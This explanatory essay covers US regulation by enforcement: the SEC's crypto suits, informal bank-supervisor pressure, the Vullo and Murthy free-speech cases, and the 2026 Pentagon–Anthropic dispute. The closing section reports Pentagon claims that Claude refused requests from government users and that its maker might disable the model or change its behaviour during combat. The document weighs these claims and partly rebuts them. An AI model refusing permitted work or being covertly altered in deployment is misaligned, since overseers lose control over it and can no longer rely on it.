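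The SEC answered the petition that December in a single paragraph. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025), the SEC disagreed that existing law was "unworkable" for digital assets, had other rules to write, and preferred to proceed by "incremental action". Having other rules to write is a fairly ordinary reason for an agency with limited staff, but it is less convincing here because the SEC had found the staff to sue the petitioner.

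The SEC did well at first in the New York case. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla allowed most of it to continue. She rejected the argument that the agency was claiming a major new power that only Congress could grant, and thought the transactions fitted comfortably within the test courts had used for decades.

Coinbase had meanwhile asked a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, to order the SEC to start writing rules. The court declined in January 2025. Courts overturn a refusal to make rules only in "the rarest and most compelling of circumstances", according to the opinion quoted in Winston & Strawn's *US Appeals Court Orders the SEC to Revisit Digital Asset Rulemaking*. The SEC also had no duty to prefer rules to enforcement, but it had to explain its choice. The court found its explanation "conclusory and insufficiently reasoned", and therefore arbitrary and capricious, and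 sent the petition back for a better one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) reports that the court agreed with the SEC on many points of substance.

Judge Stephanos Bibas went further in a separate opinion. He thought the old regulations fit the new technology poorly, and he criticised the SEC for repeatedly suing companies for non-compliance while not telling them how to comply. He warned it against giving "yet another poor explanation in an already-long line of them" (Jones Day, *Unanimous Third Circuit SEC Must Justify Crypto Rulemaking Refusal*, 2025).

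Coinbase waited 30 months for a ruling that required the SEC only to explain its refusal more fully. The SEC could have complied by refusing again with better reasons. Such a remedy is worth very little to a company that needs to know the rules before it launches a product, even though the court did all that US law normally lets it do.

In February 2025 the SEC permanently dropped its suit against Coinbase, which paid nothing. The agency told the court that it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and was not judging the merits of its claims. Thirteen months later it classified at least two of the 13 tokens in its complaint, Solana and Cardano, as digital commodities.

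### What the enforcement did to the market

The consultancy Cornerstone Research recorded 46 SEC crypto actions in 2023 and 33 in 2024. It calculated that the SEC won about $6 billion from crypto cases under Gary Gensler, chairman from April 2021 to January 2025, roughly four times the figure under his predecessor. But about $4.5 billion came from a settlement with Terraform, which was already bankrupt and would pay its other creditors first. The number of cases measures how active the agency was, but not how many violations the cases prevented or how many lawful projects people abandoned because of them.

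Event studies come closer to measuring an effect. They compare what a token's price did after an announcement with what it would normally have done, given the rest of the market. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b come from the token's earlier behaviour. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls 5% in a week, the token should fall 6%, so if it actually falls 18%, its abnormal return is −12%.

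Saggu, Ante and Kopiec (2025), in *Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts*, used this method on tokens that the SEC had called securities. They found that returns fell by about 12% over the week after the announcement, and that the effect lasted for a month. Trading volume had also changed beforehand, which suggests that some traders knew what was coming. But the SEC named many of these tokens on two consecutive days in June 2023, when it sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and then Coinbase, so the observations are far from independent. Trading volume is also only a rough guide to liquidity (how easily someone can trade without moving the price), because panic selling raises volume while making trading harder.

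A fall in a token's price can also have more than one explanation. Investors might expect exchanges to drop the token, which is a cost of enforcement. Or they might have learned that its issuer was hiding something, in which case the earlier price was too high and the suit helped them. The Ripple case fits the first explanation better, since the SEC alleged no fraud and XRP's price rose by about 70% on the day of Torres's decision.

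There is little good evidence on whether the SEC drove companies abroad. In *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (2021), Feinstein and Werbach tested whether trading moved between exchanges after regulatory announcements around the world. They found almost no effect in either direction. This counts against predictions of a mass exodus, but the study came out before the suit against Coinbase, and it tracked trading, which can stay while founders and engineers leave. Electric Capital, an investment firm that tracks public software code, estimated that the US share of crypto developers fell from 38% in 2015 to 19% in 2024. But the fall began well before the SEC's main suits, and other countries could have gained developers without the US losing any.

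Companies did adjust where they offered products. Coinbase opened an exchange in Bermuda in 2023 for customers outside the United States, but kept its main business at home. Federal bank supervisors were also discouraging banks from dealing with crypto companies at the time, so even a clear move abroad would be hard to attribute to the SEC alone. Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC hopes its newly proposed rules will reduce companies' incentives to operate offshore. The agency evidently believes the problem was real, but its stated aim doesn't show how much business moved.

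### Did companies have fair warning?

Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner since 2018, was the most persistent critic inside the agency. In 2020 she proposed giving new token networks three years to develop, during which they would publish information about themselves but would not have to register their tokens as securities. The commission never adopted her plan. She complained that the SEC told companies to "come in and register" when its forms and trading rules, designed for company shares, left many of them no workable way to do it.

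In *Regulation by Enforcement*, Brummer, Yadav and Zaring also emphasise the lack of notice. Unlike a rule-making, a lawsuit concerns one defendant's conduct, so other companies and investors have little chance to point out consequences the agency has missed.

Gensler thought the industry understood the law. "Not liking the message isn't the same thing as not receiving it," he said in a 2022 speech. Some court rulings supported him. Judges ruled for the SEC against the messaging companies Telegram and Kik in 2020, and later against LBRY and Terraform. All four had raised money by selling tokens while promising to build something that would make the tokens valuable, which is similar to the orange grove sales in the Supreme Court's Howey case. A company's lawyers might call a law unclear even when they understand it, because their client would lose under it.

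Defenders also point to the amount of fraud. Satis Group, an advisory firm, judged in 2018 that 78% of new token sales were scams, though only about 11% of the money had gone to them. The figures depend on the firm's opinion of what counted as a scam, but even a much lower share would justify acting before a rule was ready. That argument covers only the fraud cases, because lying to investors was clearly illegal regardless of what happened to Coinbase's petition. The complaint about notice concerns companies that the SEC accused only of failing to register, such as Ripple, LBRY and Coinbase.

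In those cases, the warning was much clearer for some conduct than for others. A company selling tokens directly to investors to pay for its own development had good reason after 2017 to expect enforcement action. An exchange listing tokens that strangers traded with one another had much less warning, and in 2023 two judges on the same court disagreed about how the law applied to such sales. The SEC now concedes that applying Howey to crypto "can be challenging", and that its own views, the industry's and the courts' have diverged, especially on resales. The agency's current leaders have an obvious interest in criticising their predecessors, but the court decisions on resales support them.

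The SEC could have drawn this distinction itself. It could have kept suing fraudsters and the clearest direct sellers while it wrote a rule for exchanges, where the same question was coming up for hundreds of tokens. Kaplow reasons that a rule is more useful the more often the question it settles comes up, and on that view a rule for exchanges was the one most likely to be worth the effort of writing.

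### How quickly the policy changed

Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to fire Gensler, who left on inauguration day in January 2025. The next day the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force to clarify how the law applied to crypto. Within months the SEC had dropped its suits against the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Kraken, and closed several investigations. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

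If the earlier policy had been a rule, the new leadership would have had to publish a proposal to repeal it, consider comments and give reasons that a court could review. Because the policy consisted of lawsuits, the leadership only had to stop suing to end it, and courts very rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Wu counts ease of revision among the advantages of threats, and this policy was easy to revise, but the change followed an election rather than any new discovery about tokens. Companies that had spent money complying, or had closed as LBRY did, were not compensated.

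The change also raises the question of regulatory capture. Crypto companies, with Coinbase and Ripple among the largest donors, put well over $100 million into the 2024 elections, and Trump's family has crypto businesses of its own. These facts are consistent with either an industry buying its way out of enforcement or a candidate winning and then keeping a public promise. Still, the donations show how much a company can gain by changing the official when the policy depends on the official's discretion.

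The SEC's new policy also began informally. Its March 2026 interpretation took effect on the day of publication, and the agency invited formal comments only afterwards, although the task force had already received more than 300 submissions. The interpretation sorts crypto assets into five categories and lists 16 tokens, including XRP, as examples of digital commodities. It does not replace Howey, and the SEC can revise it. The law firm Davis Polk considers it an important step but sees "critical uncertainties", above all about how long a token that is not a security remains tied to the investment contract under which a company first sold it.

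The SEC has since begun to write formal rules. In August 2026 it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. Under the proposal, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years, and a larger project up to $75 million in any 12 months, with lighter requirements than full registration, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"*. A token would stop being subject to an investment contract once the issuer had finished or permanently abandoned the essential work it promised, and had publicly certified this. The SEC's notice (2026) set an October 20 deadline for comments. In September the agency also let some companies support trading in tokenised shares for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*. By December Atkins wanted staff to begin formal rule-making on such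 shares in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026).

In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The much broader Clarity Act would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with the larger share going to the CFTC, a far smaller agency. Supporters say it would stop the rules from changing with each president, while critics say the industry chose the weaker regulator. The House passed a version in 2025, but on September 15, 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it.

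Democrats then won Congress in November, and the bill will expire on January 3, 2027 unless the Senate acts first (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects it to remain stalled until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026). The SEC cannot bring the same claims against Coinbase again, because it dropped them permanently. But if no statute or final rules are in place when the next president takes office in January 2029, a new chairman could start suing other exchanges about as quickly as the last one stopped.

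## Quiet pressure from bank and insurance supervisors

The SEC sued crypto companies in public, and some suits ended in rulings that other companies could read. Bank supervisors can change what a company does without a lawsuit or a ruling. Three federal agencies supervise most American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. The states supervise insurers and share supervision of many banks.

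### Why banks obey

Examiners inspect a typical bank every 12 to 18 months, and at the largest banks they work on site all year. They read loan files and internal records, then give the bank a confidential score from 1 to 5. A poor score can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and hold up its plans to open branches or buy a competitor. Part of the score is for management quality, which is largely a matter of opinion. An examiner who dislikes one of the bank's customers can therefore put pressure on the bank by criticising something else.

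Federal rules forbid a bank to publish examination findings without permission. This is reasonable, since news of a poor score could start a run on the bank. But it also means that a customer who loses an account usually can't find out whether an examiner influenced the decision.

Banks rarely sue their supervisors. A bank can appeal within the agency, but the same agency will examine it again next year, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a score. The bank also has little reason to fight for one customer. Suppose a customer brings in $20,000 a year and a worse score would cost the bank $2 million. A 1% chance of the worse score cancels out that income, which is enough to make the bank close the account. Most of the harm falls on the customer, who may lose a whole business.

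### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, a campaign against fraudsters who took money directly from people's bank accounts. There were too many to pursue one at a time, but all of them needed a bank to process their payments. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a bank. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud.

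The larger controversy was about lawful businesses. In 2011 the FDIC had published a list of 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high risk. The list put payday lenders, coin dealers and sellers of ammunition alongside Ponzi schemes. A banker who read it while the Justice Department was sending out subpoenas had an obvious reason to close those merchants' accounts. In May 2014 the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee accused the department of illegally cutting off legitimate businesses. The FDIC withdrew the list two months later.

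Officials replied that they were pursuing banks that knowingly processed fraudulent payments. In 2015 the Justice Department's internal ethics office cleared its lawyers of improperly targeting lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that the list had led some bankers to think the FDIC disapproved of the merchants on it. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017 and called it misguided. Payday lenders had sued the bank agencies in 2014. The FDIC settled in 2019 without paying anything, but it acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies.

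Nobody has established how many lawful businesses lost their accounts because of the operation. A bank might drop a payday lender without any prompting from an examiner, because customers dispute so many of the lender's charges. The internal inquiries are better evidence of what officials intended than of how banks responded. Calfee and Craswell's work on vague standards suggests that banks could have closed far more accounts than any official wanted, because one mistake could cost them so much.

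### The crypto pause letters

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC asked banks to hold off on cryptocurrency activity. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases documents on crypto supervision of banks* (2025) reports 25 "pause" letters to 24 institutions. Coinbase backed a freedom-of-information lawsuit to obtain the letters. In a typical letter, officials "respectfully" asked a bank to pause all crypto-related activity and promised to tell banks later what the agency expected of them.

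In February 2025 the FDIC released 175 documents, including correspondence with all 24 banks. Its new acting chairman, Travis Hill, had criticised its crypto policy before he took over. Orrick's *FDIC releases documents on cryptoasset supervision and plans policy reevaluation* (2025) describes repeated requests for information, periods of silence and directives to stop. Hill said most banks had given up. Officials had blacked out parts of the letters, and later that month the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for complete copies.

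The letters are good evidence that the FDIC held up banks' own plans, such as letting customers buy bitcoin through the bank's app. They are weaker evidence for the wider accusation, dubbed "Operation Choke Point 2.0" by critics, that supervisors told banks to close the accounts of crypto companies. In a January 2023 statement, the three agencies said they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any type of customer, but they also warned that issuing or holding crypto-assets on public networks was very likely to be unsafe for a bank. A cautious banker could easily have taken the warning more seriously than the reassurance.

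Supervisors had grounds for concern. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and crypto customers withdrew about $8 billion from Silvergate, a California bank, in the last three months of that year. Silvergate announced in March 2023 that it would close. But the FDIC had sent its first pause letters months before FTX failed. The FDIC's inspector general reported in October 2023 that the agency had set no timetable for reviewing banks' answers and had not told the banks what would end the review.

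Asking a bank to wait while officials study a new product is ordinary supervision, but a request with no end date works much like a ban that the agency never has to justify. The FDIC could have avoided this by giving itself 90 days to object. In March 2025 it told banks they no longer needed to notify it before starting permitted crypto activities.

### Removing "reputation risk"

Supervisors often justified this kind of pressure by citing reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. The OCC made it one of nine categories of risk in 1995, and the FDIC added it to its manuals at about the same time. Both agencies stopped using it in 2025, and in April 2026 they made the change binding with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), which took effect on June 9. The rule forbids their staff to criticise a bank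 over reputation risk, even informally. Staff also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically unpopular business.

The agencies argued that examiners had no reliable way to predict public opinion, so their personal views could influence what they told banks. The OCC also found that, after accounting for banks' overall examination scores, its reputation scores did not help predict which banks would fail. That evidence is not conclusive, because if an examiner warns a bank away from a damaging customer and the bank survives, the warning will look useless in the data. But the agencies knew of no bank that had got into serious trouble mainly because of its reputation. Opponents cited the bank failures of spring 2023, and the agencies answered that depositors had lost confidence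 in those banks' finances, which examiners may still criticise.

Some commenters on the proposal wanted the agencies to keep reputation risk as a category and define it better. The agencies replied that nobody had suggested a workable measure. Other commenters said there was too little evidence that supervisors had caused banks to drop customers. The agencies did not settle that question, because they thought the potential for misuse was reason enough to act. They also declined to decide whether their past use of reputation risk had been unlawful.

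An examiner can still object to a customer on other grounds, such as fraud or money laundering. The agencies anticipated that staff might use these grounds as a pretext, and the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) applies the ban to reputation risk whatever label an examiner gives it. But examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether staff obey the rule.

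The rule also does not cover state supervisors or the Federal Reserve. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026), the Federal Reserve proposed similar restrictions on itself in February 2026. President Trump had already put pressure on banks in the other direction with an August 2025 executive order, which told regulators to look for banks that had dropped customers for political or religious reasons and to consider fining them.

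### The line between persuasion and coercion

The main constitutional limit on such pressure comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect the morals of young people sent a paperback distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable. It reminded him that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity, and told him that local police had the lists and that his cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer visited to check. The distributor withdrew the books, some of which may have been legal.

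The commission argued that it only gave advice and could not punish anyone. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the advice as a threat. Officials may argue forcefully, but they may not threaten punishment to suppress speech, even if they threaten a middleman rather than the speaker.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied this principle to a financial supervisor. Maria Vullo ran the New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. In October 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest US gun-rights group, offered to its members. The policy covered intentional criminal acts and the NRA was promoting it without a licence, both of which were illegal in New York.

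In February 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London, according to the NRA's complaint. She told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She also raised legal violations across the market that were unrelated to the NRA, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, which Lloyd's agreed to do. Other organisations, including the New York State Bar Association, allegedly offered similar policies.

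In April Vullo sent letters encouraging insurers and financial institutions to review their ties to the NRA and manage their "reputational risks". Soon afterwards, the insurance companies Lloyd's, Chubb and Lockton signed settlements with fines totalling $13.3 million. Chubb and Lockton also agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

Lower courts had been using four factors to decide whether an official had persuaded or coerced someone. The justices called them useful guides, none of which settles a case alone:

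| Factor | *Bantam Books* | *Vullo*, as the NRA alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Notices close to orders | Mild letters, but a blunt private meeting |
| The official's power | Could recommend prosecution | Could investigate, bring civil charges, settle for fines and refer crimes to prosecutors |
| The recipient's reaction | Withdrew the books | Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA |
| Mention of consequences | Cooperation would avoid a referral | Cooperation would avoid action on unrelated violations |

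Vullo's best argument was that the insurers had broken the law. Regulators routinely settle cases by offering leniency, and a supervisor shouldn't have to ignore a violation because the offender has political opinions. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this argument in 2022 and found her letters even-handed in tone. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said the appeals court was wrong to consider each act separately, because the meeting changed how an insurer would read the letters. Vullo could punish the illegal policies, but not to punish the NRA's advocacy. The Court also said that an offer to overlook other violations could be as coercive as a threat.

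The justices also explained why officials might prefer to pressure a middleman. An insurer cares less about the NRA's message than the NRA does, so it is less willing to anger a regulator over it.

### What the NRA won

The Supreme Court decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation. It sent the case back to the appeals court to consider qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

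In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit ruled that Vullo had qualified immunity. In the earlier cases, officials had pressured speakers or those who carried their speech, such as a billboard company. Insurers did not carry the NRA's speech, and no decision before 2018 clearly covered pressure on them. The judges added that they had got the constitutional question wrong themselves in 2022, so they could hardly expect an official to have got it right in 2018.

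On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026). The NRA had sued in May 2018. After almost eight years, it had won a unanimous decision but no damages, and no court had heard evidence on whether its account of the Lloyd's meeting was true.

The next state supervisor who does what Vullo allegedly did will find it much harder to claim immunity, because the 2024 decision now gives officials clear warning. But because the Second Circuit compared the facts of earlier cases so closely, an official who uses a new kind of middleman or a new kind of pressure may still be able to argue for immunity.

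### Who can sue

A month after *Vullo*, the court decided a case about federal pressure on social media companies. Biden administration officials had urged the companies to remove posts that the officials considered misinformation about Covid-19 and elections. Some messages were heated. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". Two states and five users sued, and lower courts ordered several agencies to stop coercing the companies.

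In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out that order by six votes to three without deciding whether officials had coerced the platforms. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Because they wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts in response to the officials they were suing.

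Proving that official pressure had caused a restriction was hard even for past restrictions, because it required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it. Facebook had announced stricter Covid rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes refused requests. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before most of the contacts. By the time she sued in 2022, the pressure had largely died down.

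It is reasonable to require proof that a company would not have made the same decision without official pressure, but this test is hardest to meet where the pressure is most private. The company knows why it acted but often doesn't want to sue, and its users can't see the messages. Officials can also get what they want and stop the pressure before a court hears the case. A crypto company that suspects an examiner of pressing its bank to close its account would also struggle to prove it, because the examination records are confidential.

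The majority noted that past harm would matter much more in a claim for damages. That is little help against federal officials, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the court had refused to let people claim damages from them for retaliation against speech unless Congress provides for it. An 1871 civil-rights statute allows such claims against state officials like Vullo.

In March 2026, after the change of administration, the remaining *Murthy* plaintiffs and the Justice Department agreed to the terms of a *Consent Decree* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. Two other plaintiffs had already withdrawn because they had taken jobs in the Trump administration. For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General and two agencies from threatening five named social media platforms to make them remove protected speech. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts and does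 not cover the White House or the FBI. If officials violate it, the court can order little more than a retraction.

### Threats that have nothing to do with speech

*Bantam Books* forbids government coercion only when it violates freedom of speech. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson emphasised in a separate opinion in *Vullo* that governments enforce ordinary laws by threatening penalties, so a plaintiff has to show how the coercion violated someone's freedom of speech. Selling insurance isn't speech, but the NRA had a case because Vullo had allegedly interfered with its insurance to punish its advocacy. If Vullo had wanted insurers to drop gun groups only because the groups' policies were badly designed, the same pressure would probably not have violated the First Amendment.

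The FDIC's pause letters fall outside the doctrine because the agency could stop a bank from selling bitcoin without restricting its speech. A bank that objected would have had to argue under administrative law that the FDIC had exceeded its powers or should have written a rule. Courts usually hear such claims only against a final decision, and the agency could have replied that a request to pause was not final. The payday lenders' suit ran into this difficulty in 2015, when a judge dismissed their administrative-law claims but let them continue to argue that the agencies had denied them due process.

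Most of what officials want from AI labs is also conduct, such as testing a model or delaying its release. There are exceptions. Missouri's attorney general wrote to AI companies about their chatbots' answers on President Trump, and Anthropic won a ruling that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its public statements. But an official who privately threatens a lab's contracts unless it holds back a model is probably not violating the rule in *Bantam Books*, however severe the threat, if the official's only concern is the model's hacking ability.

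## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic to make it lift two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supply-chain risk. The company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute.

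The lawsuits made public emails and memos that would normally have stayed private. Judge Rita Lin drew on them in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the dispute at length. The two sides agreed on most of what happened, but not on why the government acted as it did.

### The clause and the two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with looser terms than the commercial one. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

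In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

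Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the uses that worried him most. The Pentagon answered that Congress and the courts set the limits on military power, and a supplier should not add its own. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to switch.

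### Two threats that did not fit together

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not say that the models were unsafe or open to tampering. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

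He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or anyone affiliated with it, or with any other agency. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs.

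The designation would have implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, which conflicted with using the Defense Production Act to treat it as indispensable. The two threats make more sense as bargaining, since both were meant to win the same clause. If Hegseth had really feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models, forcing it to supply them for uses it opposed would have increased the danger. A defender could still say that a product can be valuable even if its maker is unreliable, and that a negotiator is entitled to mention every power he might have.

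On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The company later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. A company that cared only about expected cost might well have signed. Anthropic said it refused because giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up.

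### Announcement first, findings afterwards

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its technology. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

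In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and he directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin pointed out in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that taken literally this meant a company with a Claude chatbot for its customers could not be a defence contractor.

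Many agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude, and a State Department official told colleagues "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also stopped using Claude, although the agency has no role in national security.

On Monday, March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on Tuesday, and Anthropic received notices under two statutes on Wednesday, March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Soon afterwards the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

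### The two statutes

Congress passed the law now numbered 10 U.S.C. § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare, a national-security law publication. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Officials had rarely used either, and a separate Lawfare analysis found only one publicly reported case, from September 2025. Lin wrote in March that no official had ever applied the label to an American company.

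| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same kinds of sabotage, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National-security systems | The agency's information technology more broadly |
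| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies delay |
| Other safeguards | A report to Congress on the milder measures considered, and a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The agency must specify which kinds of exclusion it may use |
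| Where to sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using a designated supplier in their work for it. Hegseth's post had forbidden contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which neither law lets the secretary do. The government eventually conceded in court that this part of the post had no statutory basis, but Hegseth did not withdraw it. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an order blocking it.

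Hegseth had threatened some things he could lawfully do and some he could not. A contractor reading his post on a Friday evening could not easily tell which was which. It also had little reason to test the threats, because the Pentagon could quietly decline to give it another contract.

### The Pentagon's best case

The government's argument starts with how Anthropic makes Claude. A rifle manufacturer cannot influence what a soldier does with the rifle after delivery, but an AI company trains its product to behave in certain ways. Judge Gregory Katsas set this out in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic disables some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles, which Amodei has described as giving the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". The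 Pentagon can remove a contract clause but not a behavior trained into Claude, which it may not discover until the model refuses an instruction.

Testing reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Engineers cannot fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, and a war will produce situations that no tester anticipated. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

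The Pentagon also had specific reasons to worry about Anthropic. The company's leaders had told it that some lawful uses were unacceptable. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, according to Katsas. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Then, during a military operation overseas, an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software vendor about how it was using Claude.

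A commander who knew all this could doubt that the next model would do as he asked, even if he didn't think anyone at Anthropic was a traitor. If a refusal during an operation could get people killed, even a small chance of one might be too much. Letting the Pentagon's own contract lapse would not remove that risk, because defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military.

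Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove the officials who decide how the military uses force, but not the managers of a software company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. He also filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

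The government's factual case weakened as the lawsuits went on. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic's witnesses said that it cannot see, alter or shut off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17, but a week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version.

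The details also made the incidents look less serious. In the refusal the government cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's part in the overseas operation.

The Pentagon hurt its case most by conceding that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Every lab shapes how its models behave, so the Pentagon's argument about training would justify excluding all of them. Only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. A buyer may reasonably distrust a supplier who disagrees about how to use the product, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help with its own replacement, which a saboteur would not normally do.

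### Judge Lin's rulings

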